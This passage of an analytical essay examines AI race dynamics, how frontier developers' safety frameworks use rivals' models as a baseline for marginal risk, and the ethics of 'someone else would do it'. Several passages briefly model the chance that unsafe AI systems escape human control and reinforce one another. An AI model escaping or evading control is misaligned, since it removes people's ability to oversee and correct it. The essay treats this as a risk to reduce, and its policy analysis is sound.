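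The leader in an AI race might not keep its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose highest level can withstand top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. They place AI companies at level two or three, so a foreign government might steal the leader's model. A state that feared losing could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

A developer should also ask how much it adds to the chance that some careful developer wins. The example so far has had only one careful developer. Now suppose the rival is certain to build, and another developer, exactly as good as ours, would beat it half the time if we stayed out. If we take part, the chance that one of the two careful developers wins rises to 60%. Our contribution is worth about nine points, compared with 55 if we had been the only careful developer. For a company such as Anthropic, this comparison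 depends on which other developers count as careful, which its supporters and critics dispute.

### What another competitor costs

In 2016, when an AI race was still largely hypothetical, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented an early formal model of one. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The teams' enmity towards each other, e, also ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers that victory no better than disaster.

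If all the teams know how capable the others are, the leading team's safety level is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up. If the leader is any more careful than this, the runner-up would rather take extra risks and overtake it than let it win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner has only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. Reducing enmity to 0.4 raises that chance to 50%.

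More teams usually mean smaller leads. If capabilities are spread at random over a fixed range, the leader's advantage is on average a third of that range with two teams but only a sixth with five. In the model, the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity, or more knowledge of one another's capabilities. This shows how good intentions can fail to prevent a dangerous race. But because all the teams have the same enmity and want to avoid disaster equally, the model can't show whether a more careful newcomer would do more good than harm.

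Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to worry about speed. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they will probably know less about safety when AI reaches a given level of capability.

Slowing development might slow safety research too, if Bostrom is right that researchers learn most from a finished system. But faster AI development can't do much to speed up a treaty or a public debate. Testing also loses much of its value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when it finds a dangerous model.

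The "Acceleration dynamics" section of Anthropic's February report had already covered much of what its August account lists, including the investment that Anthropic's success attracts and distillation (training on its models' outputs). Anthropic forbids distillation and tries to prevent it. Competitors may also benefit from leaks, or learn how to improve their own models by studying Claude. By reserving computing power, Anthropic also encourages suppliers to provide more of it. So even if Anthropic kept the direct risks from its own models low, it might help other developers build similar systems without similar safeguards.

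Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI increases or reduces the overall risk. Acceleration might leave less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, to improve safety practices, and for the rest of the world to adapt and regulate. But besides its point about scarce hardware, Anthropic suggests that acceleration could preserve the lead of democracies. It could also make highly advanced AI more likely to come from something like today's methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some others to give AI dangerous goals.

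The point about democracies is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of how it speeds up other developers. Distillation and leaks mainly help developers that are behind, including any in authoritarian countries, so they would shrink a democratic lead.

Anthropic can reduce some of these effects by keeping models to itself, as it has with Model 2, though Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic may be withholding the model partly because it worries about accelerating others. Withholding the model prevents outsiders from distilling it, but Anthropic can still use it to speed up its own research.

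Taking part could worsen the race enough to cancel its benefit. On these numbers, if the rival is certain to build and ours is the only careful developer, taking part is worthwhile unless it makes the outcome more than 55 points worse, whoever wins. If another careful developer would win half the time without us, the limit is nine points. Nobody has measured the real effect, so this premise has little evidence even where the claims about rivals are convincing.

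### Payoffs for racing and restraint

The fact that everyone is racing doesn't show that racing is in anyone's interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city that doesn't know what is inside gains nothing by having the biggest horse. Grace thinks people use the idea of a race to excuse imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination. Both excuses hold only if racing is worthwhile for the competitors.

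Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that it isn't, using four versions of a game between two actors, typically states. They begin with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then revise them in light of their own arguments. The payoffs are for one actor, but the game is the same for both:

| Version | Neither races | Only this actor races | Both race | Only the other races |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
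| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also less valuable | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Restraint also brings cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the supporters' version, the actors face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up with a payoff of 2 when they could have had 3. Making the race more dangerous lowers that payoff to 1 but doesn't change either actor's best choice.

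Reducing the value of winning changes less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant: never worse than restraint and sometimes better. If the other actor holds back, an actor gets 3 either way. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A cautious government should therefore still race if it sees any chance that the other will.

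The case against racing depends on raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The game then becomes a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each actor does better by holding back if it expects the other to do so. With these payoffs, an actor does better by racing only if the other actor is more than two-thirds likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the change by arguing that cooperation and deterrence can limit the dangers of AI, and that cooperation may also make war less likely.

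They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. But a government also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the game would still be a stag hunt, yet racing would be the better choice whenever the other state was more than 9% likely to race. The argument shows that cooperation could be rational for self-interested states, but not that they should trust each other.

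Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma, but with much more at stake. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. Their reasoning implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and the state left behind gets 0, though their published table has these the other way round. With the payoffs their reasoning implies, a state should hold back unless the other is more than 89% likely to race. Inspections would therefore only have to make each state reasonably confident that the other was complying.

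Both papers concern national survival, so their arguments apply less well to companies. A company that races and comes second may still earn billions, and its shareholders would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Companies may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if their governments face a stag hunt, which is a reason for governments to intervene.

### Whether states could keep an agreement

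Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about monitoring because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Arms control tends to fail when inspectors can check compliance only by learning other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman argue that this should be less of a problem for superintelligence, since states could easily distinguish such a project from ordinary civilian AI and could keep its computers separate from military ones.

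That distinction already looks doubtful. Companies such as Anthropic sell access to some of their most capable models and use related ones for research, so an inspector couldn't tell from above what a data centre was for. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are so similar. They also acknowledge that a superintelligence project would be harder to monitor if developers could train AI across many small sites or with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

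An agreement might therefore delay AI development for years even if it weren't permanent. The delay would still be valuable if researchers and governments used the time well, as in Bostrom's calculations about waiting. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, has argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Council on Foreign Relations agrees with Anthropic's warning about the technology but thinks the company understates the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling it.

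Some proposals rely less on trust. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow the most advanced projects for a while, but they worry about what would happen if cyberattacks stopped working and the only remaining threat was a missile strike. They don't reach a firm view on whether states should try this kind of deterrence.

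Rendall and colleagues recommend, more modestly, that countries share what they learn about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want the Soviets to lose control of their weapons either. A country could likewise share methods of controlling AI, even without an agreement to slow down. Developers and governments therefore have more choices than racing or leaving AI development to a rival.

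### The case for racing to a lead

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still argue that the safest race is one with a clear leader. In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy American lead would provide "room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could give up part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, and use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's work partly supports him, because in their model a larger lead lets the winner take more precautions.

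The plan requires the leader to give up some of its advantage just when it seems most valuable. A developer that is two months ahead and fears that a rival will win may not feel able to give up either month. Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington will make safety a priority, when the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

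An American project to win the race by a decisive margin would also succeed only if China didn't stop it. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for any such project. If Chinese spies can steal its research, China will keep up. If they can't, China may attack the project before it finishes.

Supporters of racing have a stronger case when their rival is truly committed to racing. In all four versions of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, an actor's worst result is to hold back while the other side races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what an actor should do if its opponent is certain to race. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, partly because each side can influence what the other does.

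### How racing creates rivals

The chance that a rival will build advanced AI depends partly on whether our developer does. Racing can persuade a rival that it needs to race as well, or that mutual restraint is impossible. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could have this effect on China. A developer that races because it expects a rival to race may help make that prediction come true.

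Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival is committed and will build advanced AI whatever our developer does, and a 70% chance that it is reactive and will build only if our developer does. If our developer builds, it will see the rival racing in either case, and may well conclude that the rival would have built anyway, so that q is 1. In fact q is 0.3, which is high enough to justify building if the alternative is a world without advanced AI, but too low if the alternative is coordination.

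A reactive rival may also become committed. Once it has hired researchers, raised money and built data centres, it might carry on even if our developer stopped. Suppose q has risen to 0.9 by then. The table compares building, which is still worth 145 on average, with never having started and with stopping now.

| If the rival doesn't build | Gain over never having started | Gain over stopping now |
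|---|---:|---:|
| No advanced AI | +6 | +48 |
| Coordination | −25 | +44 |

If the alternative is coordination, the developer did harm on average by entering the race, but it would also do harm by leaving now. It can truthfully say that the world is better off with it in the race than if it dropped out tomorrow, but it helped create the situation that makes this true.

Developers can answer that their rivals have many reasons of their own to build advanced AI. Google owned DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and businesses will pay for better AI whether or not Anthropic sells it. If Anthropic closed, investors would still know how profitable AI can be. This is a good argument against expecting much from one company's exit today, but it is weaker support for the claim that people are better off because the company entered the race.

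A developer could learn more about its rivals by making a conditional offer, such as promising to pause if the other leading developers also pause and allow inspections. Katzke and Futerman discuss such commitments between states, though they doubt that any promise could be strong enough when a state's survival is at stake, and put more faith in verification. If rivals refused a serious offer, that would be much better evidence that they were committed to racing than their current behavior, since the developer is racing too.

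## Rival models as the baseline for acceptable risk

Frontier developers already make some promises that depend on what their rivals do. These promises appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which a company says which abilities would make a model dangerous and how it will protect people from it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow themselves to consider rivals' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A competitor's carelessness can therefore affect specific decisions, such as how strongly a company protects its models from theft.

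### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from an AI system, or from all of them together, without comparison to anything. Safety standards tend to take this approach. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that one international safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Marginal risk is what a model adds to a baseline:

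marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline world

This has the same form as Feit's formula for benefit, so it depends just as heavily on which world one subtracts.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody can reliably estimate the absolute risk of one. But researchers can test, for example, whether people with a model's help get further in planning a cyberattack than people with only the internet.

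*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes control. It adds that marginal risk should not be expressed as a percentage of the existing risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without language models, which it estimates from historical rates and past incidents, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Since loss of control can't happen without AI, its marginal risk compared with a world without AI equals its total risk.

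### The tools of 2023 or the riskiest model available

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate two baselines that companies tend to mix up. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available.

Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands is 1% if attackers have only the tools of 2023, 3% if they also have the riskiest models now available, and 3.2% once a new model joins them (these numbers are invented). AI has added 2.2 percentage points of risk relative to the pre-AI baseline, but the new model adds only 0.2 points relative to the post-AI baseline, so its developer can call it safe.

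If every developer reasons this way, the risk can compound. Under a rule that lets each new model be up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one available, the latest model could be 2.7 times as risky as the original baseline after 20 releases and more than 11 times as risky after 50, even though every release passed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. A model 25% riskier than the rest would fail, but a company could reach the same level of risk through five releases that each passed. Each release can raise the baseline for the next, much as a shifting baseline led Pauly's fisheries scientists to overlook the missing tuna.

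There is still a good case for using the post-AI baseline to judge a single release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model anyone can download adds very little risk if it merely repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. That seems right, since a terrorist who already has an equivalent tool gains little from another. But the framework acknowledges that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* accepts comparison with other models as one useful measure, but rejects letting a company justify an open release by comparing it with the company's own previous one. Developers can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so a release can easily raise this baseline, which then hardly ever falls.

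Other industries also use marginal risk, but not always with the riskiest existing product as the baseline. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That rule gets stricter as trains get safer, whereas a comparison with the riskiest available AI model gets laxer whenever somebody releases a riskier one.

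Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and publish more about what drives the risk. They also want developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because a developer that reports only post-AI figures may not know when the combined risk has become unacceptable.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

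Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic originally undertook to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Each major version gave rivals a larger role:

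| Version | What rivals might do | How Anthropic could respond |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A "clearly bad actor" is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it | Loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments |
| October 2024 to 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
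| February 2026 | Other developers might carry on without strong protections | Treat the most demanding protections as recommendations for the whole industry |

The 2023 exception was for an emergency, but the 2024 clause covered the much more ordinary case of a competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic justified the clause by the post-AI baseline, writing that the extra risk from its own models would be "small" in such a case.

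Until 2026, these were exceptions to a general promise. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped that language in February 2026. Anthropic said the change was a response to a collective action problem, in which total risk depends on what several developers do and none can reduce it alone.

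Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the earlier version promised to reduce the company's absolute risk "without regard to" whether other developers would do the same. This leaves out the earlier version's escape clause, which, as Williams and Freund point out, made all the commitments conditional in principle, though Anthropic let people think the promise to pause was binding.

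In their view, the main change was the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. For future models it now starts from weaker ones, and will adopt the strongest only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would have the same effect if everyone always knew what rivals were doing. When nobody is sure, strong protections stay in place under the old rule but not under the new one.

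Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. It mainly gave up a future standard for guarding models against theft by states, which is level four on the five-level security scale that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the new version. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. Some protections might also be impossible for one company, since the RAND report that sets out the security scale calls its highest level "currently not possible".

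### What the policy requires now

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling these risks unavoidable assumes that rivals will build dangerous AI whatever Anthropic does, which the race argument has to prove.

The policy does make Anthropic explain itself when it uses this kind of argument. If it finds that the absolute risk from the industry's systems is high, and goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk analysis, it must also report:

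- how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its decision
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The benefits analysis resembles the one in Anthropic's February Risk Report, but here it would help justify a risk that Anthropic itself considers high.

If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide, then inform the board and the trust. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it adds little to the total. This partly addresses Alaga and Chen's concern, but the company still judges whether the industry's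 risk is high and whether the comparison with rivals played a major role.

An appendix describes when Anthropic will delay AI work based on its position relative to competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs.

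Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation usually assumed in the race argument. The promise about leading may also seldom apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence about models its competitors haven't released, and leads probably last only a few months. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement when it would lose the most by stopping.

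### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It allows OpenAI to adjust its own required safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. Then it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. In a separate document on its legal obligations, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

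OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old one in an important respect. It applies only if a rival has developed or released the dangerous model, while Anthropic's also applied if a rival was about to do so. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives a reason to prefer OpenAI's rule. If companies count the risks they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

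Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention competitors' models. In the second, in February 2025, the company said that following its own protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones. It removed that statement in September 2025 but kept the idea. Under the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google DeepMind writes, the marginal risk from releasing its own model "is likely low". The company may also judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. For AI that could fully automate AI research, it recommends level-four security but stresses, much as Anthropic does, that the whole field must adopt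 it.

All three companies use an old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and a current one to help decide how much protection is enough:

| Company | Baseline for calling a model dangerous | Baseline that can affect its protections |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons | Other developers' AI systems |
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for known chemical and biological threats | Rivals' dangerous models and their safeguards |
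| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI, for misuse | Other public models and their safeguards |

Using both a fixed baseline and a current one is reasonable. The fixed baseline prevents a model from seeming harmless just because others are equally dangerous, and the current one can show where an expensive protection would achieve little. But a company that uses both can find its model dangerous against the fixed baseline, then decide on the basis of the current one that weaker protection is enough.

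Nothing in the three frameworks indicates that a company has lowered an existing safeguard because of a rival's model. According to Anthropic's policy as of July 2026, the situation the company feared "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. Google DeepMind's framework has no such requirement for its comparison with rivals, so the company could factor a competitor's poor safeguards into a release decision without outsiders knowing.

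### When the total stays the same

Williams and colleagues examined the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. These were the three above and those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that people can download. Amazon's wording is vaguer and might include other models. Meta's goes furthest, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would reach the threshold.

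The reasoning behind these rules is that a company may spend a great deal on its own safeguards and hardly reduce the danger if a competitor's equally capable model will help anyone make a weapon. This justifies weaker safeguards only if the company knows that the competitor's model is as capable and less well protected, and that weakening its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.

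Companies find it hard to judge the risks of their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established whether the model needed them. Judging a competitor's model is harder, because the competitor may exaggerate what the model can do and keep its safeguards secret. The company making the comparison also has a commercial reason to overestimate the risk of its competitor's model.

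Even with perfect information, total risk may rise. Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which the total risk from deliberate misuse would stay level. Attackers must know about the competitor's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may just use the best-known chatbot, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

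Accidents are a clearer problem because the harm they cause grows with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot without certain safeguards seriously harms one in a million users each year. A competitor that offers such a chatbot to 50 million users harms 50 people a year. If another developer with 200 million users drops the same safeguards, it harms 200 people who would otherwise have been unharmed, even though its chatbot is no worse than the competitor's.

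The comparison works just as badly for loss of control. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second like it nearly doubles the chance that at least one will escape. Several escaped models might also strengthen one another. The reasoning in these clauses therefore fits only a fairly narrow case, in which a well-informed attacker could just as easily use someone else's model. None of the three companies limits its comparison to such attackers, although Google DeepMind leaves out competitors' models when judging whether deployment safeguards against misaligned AI are sufficient.

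### How standards could slip

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparisons with rivals could erode safety standards across the industry. The first, which they call a race to the bottom, is sudden. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and most developers are at 80 when another releases an equally capable model at 30. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the others could lower their safeguards to 31 if they thought this wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above the competitor's prevents companies from endlessly undercutting each other, but the least careful company still sets the standard for everyone.

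The other is gradual. Suppose ten companies each release two models a year, and each release adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. In three years the chance rises by 12 points, though nobody approved an increase larger than 0.2 points. This kind of buildup is most likely if no regulator tracks the total. The European Union's AI rules may not prevent it. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice seems to allow companies to compare themselves with open models when deciding how to guard against theft, but is less clear about other safety measures.

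### Three developers and a lone pause

An example from an online discussion of marginal risk shows how little the figure can reveal when the total is very high. Each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. Whoever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made its system safe, in which case that system prevents dangerous ones from arising later. Otherwise everyone dies. With n independent developers, the chance of catastrophe is

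0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds less than three points of risk, taking the other two as given. Their marginal risks sum to less than nine points, so about 80 points of the total are missing from every developer's figure. If all three stopped together, the whole risk would disappear.

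Marginal risk is much more informative when the danger is small. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 of the 2.97 percentage points of total risk, almost exactly a third. Marginal risk is least informative when developers' risks are linked. If they all used the same methods, so that either all three or none could build the dangerous system, the chance of catastrophe would be 72% with one developer or with three, and the second and third would add no risk.

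The companies can use the same arithmetic in their defence. If one of these three developers paused by itself, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 89.28% to 86.4%. Anthropic goes further in its reply, arguing that a lone pause could make matters worse by letting developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Suppose one of the three is more careful, so that its system has a 50% chance of being safe instead of 10%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 76% with all three in the race, and rises to 86.4% if the careful one pauses. On these assumptions, a lone pause by the careful developer increases the danger whenever its system's chance of being safe is above about 19%, roughly twice its rivals'.

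Anthropic's reply can be right about a lone pause, but it can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because a 76% risk is terrible even if the alternative is 86.4%. The calculation also leaves out any effect the careful developer has on how fast the others move. And it concerns leaving the race, which is a much bigger step than keeping a safeguard that a competitor lacks. A safeguard may take money and time, but a company that keeps it can usually go on studying safety and selling its models. The reply therefore supports continuing to build AI much more strongly than it supports weakening protections.

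Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's new policy, but came to think that dropping the promise to pause was better than the likely alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it might have fallen behind by honouring it, or it could have used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They value the Risk Reports that came with the change, but fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also argue that if, as Anthropic reasons, no developer can bring down the total risk alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that binds all developers.

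## Whether it matters that someone else would have done it

A company might excuse building frontier AI, or weakening a safeguard that a rival lacks, by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly using examples about weapons, murder and rescue, about how much this excuses when it is true and the other party would have done worse.

### George and the weapons laboratory

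In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), his debate with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate. George is in poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who would pursue the research with more zeal. He wants George to take the job partly because that zeal alarms him.

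Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, will normally tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons research will go more slowly. Williams traces this verdict to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the faster research that results from the other chemist's greater zeal.

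Williams objects that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons, and the consequentialist asks him to drop that commitment whenever somebody else's plans change which choice has the best outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it cuts him off from the convictions behind his actions. He thinks George would be wrong to take the job.

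Williams doesn't think people should always refuse to take part. In his other example, a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams suspects that Jim should accept, though he denies that this is obvious. But if Jim refuses and the captain says that Jim has left him no alternative, the captain is lying. Likewise, our developer's refusal might give a rival developer an opportunity, but wouldn't force it to build anything.

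The integrity objection applies more to people than to companies. It gives an engineer who opposes advanced AI a good reason to turn down a job at a frontier developer, even if a more reckless engineer will take it. It has much less force against a founder who thinks advanced AI will be wonderful in the right hands, because building it doesn't conflict with her commitments. Someone who has spent her career on AI safety might even feel that her integrity requires her to help build it.

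### Glover on refusing

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considers the same excuse, that someone else would have done it, from a consequentialist point of view. He points out that if this excuse always worked, it would cover contract killers and the supervisor of a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen, since somebody could always be found for those jobs. Most people reject it in these cases, but anyone who judges an act by the difference it makes will find it hard to refute.

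Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. If the description of the act includes that someone else is ready to step in, the answer is the same as before. If the description leaves that out, Glover warns, acting on the answer can be disastrous, as when a country disarms alone in front of an armed enemy.

Glover is more hopeful about arguments from side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something more useful to do. Her refusal may make the field less respectable among her colleagues, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If she takes the job planning to work as slowly as she can without being fired, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of her life. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a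 climate where social pressures are less".

Williams thought George was too obscure to set a precedent, and Glover accepts that an unknown scientist's refusal matters less than Bertrand Russell's would. A frontier developer is much closer to Russell in prominence. When a company with a reputation for caution joins a race, others may conclude that joining is respectable, and they would notice if it left.

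Glover also rejects the idea that a contribution too small to notice counts for nothing. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm. He limits this principle to harms that come in degrees, which excludes election results but includes a developer's effect on the speed of a race. If ten companies together leave safety researchers with five fewer years, none can excuse itself by saying that six months hardly matters.

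Side effects may be too weak to outweigh the needs of an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects. The remaining argument for refusing is a view that Glover names after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come to rule the world, but not with his help. Glover objects that other people usually suffer when someone refuses to take part in a wrong. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. She kicks away the sinners who try to hold on to her, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

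Glover concludes that we can admire people who refuse and still think they chose wrongly. He also replies to Williams that someone can overrule a moral feeling without losing her integrity, since a person revolted by animal experiments may decide on reflection that medicine needs them. This is a fair point about people who change their minds, but George still thinks the research is wrong.

The legal philosopher John Gardner sees a puzzle in the idea of clean hands. If a wrong will happen whatever I do, how can I be implicated in it? The same puzzle arises in philosophical work on harm.

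### Two assassins

Gus shoots a politician dead. If he had not, a second assassin, Hal, would have shot the politician a moment later. This is a case of preemption. The politician is no worse off than he would have been without Gus, so on the counterfactual comparative account, which measures harm by the difference an act makes, Gus did him no harm overall. Hal did him none either, because Hal never fired. Yet Gus seems to have harmed the politician severely by killing him.

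The result is even stranger if Hal had planned to torture the politician to death. Gus then left the politician better off than he would otherwise have been, so on this account Gus benefited him. A developer makes the same comparison when its only justification is that its rival plans to do something worse.

Defenders of the account can accept this and still say that Gus is guilty because he meant to kill, had no right to, and did the politician a terrible harm in one respect, even if he made no difference overall. This reply is consistent, but it implies that someone can wrong another person as gravely as possible without making anybody worse off. A developer could therefore prove that it had made nobody worse off without showing that it had wronged nobody.

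Others revise the account. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a version that he says avoids the problem. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. Critics doubt that any such revision works, especially when the person who acted could have left the victim alone.

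### What people do together

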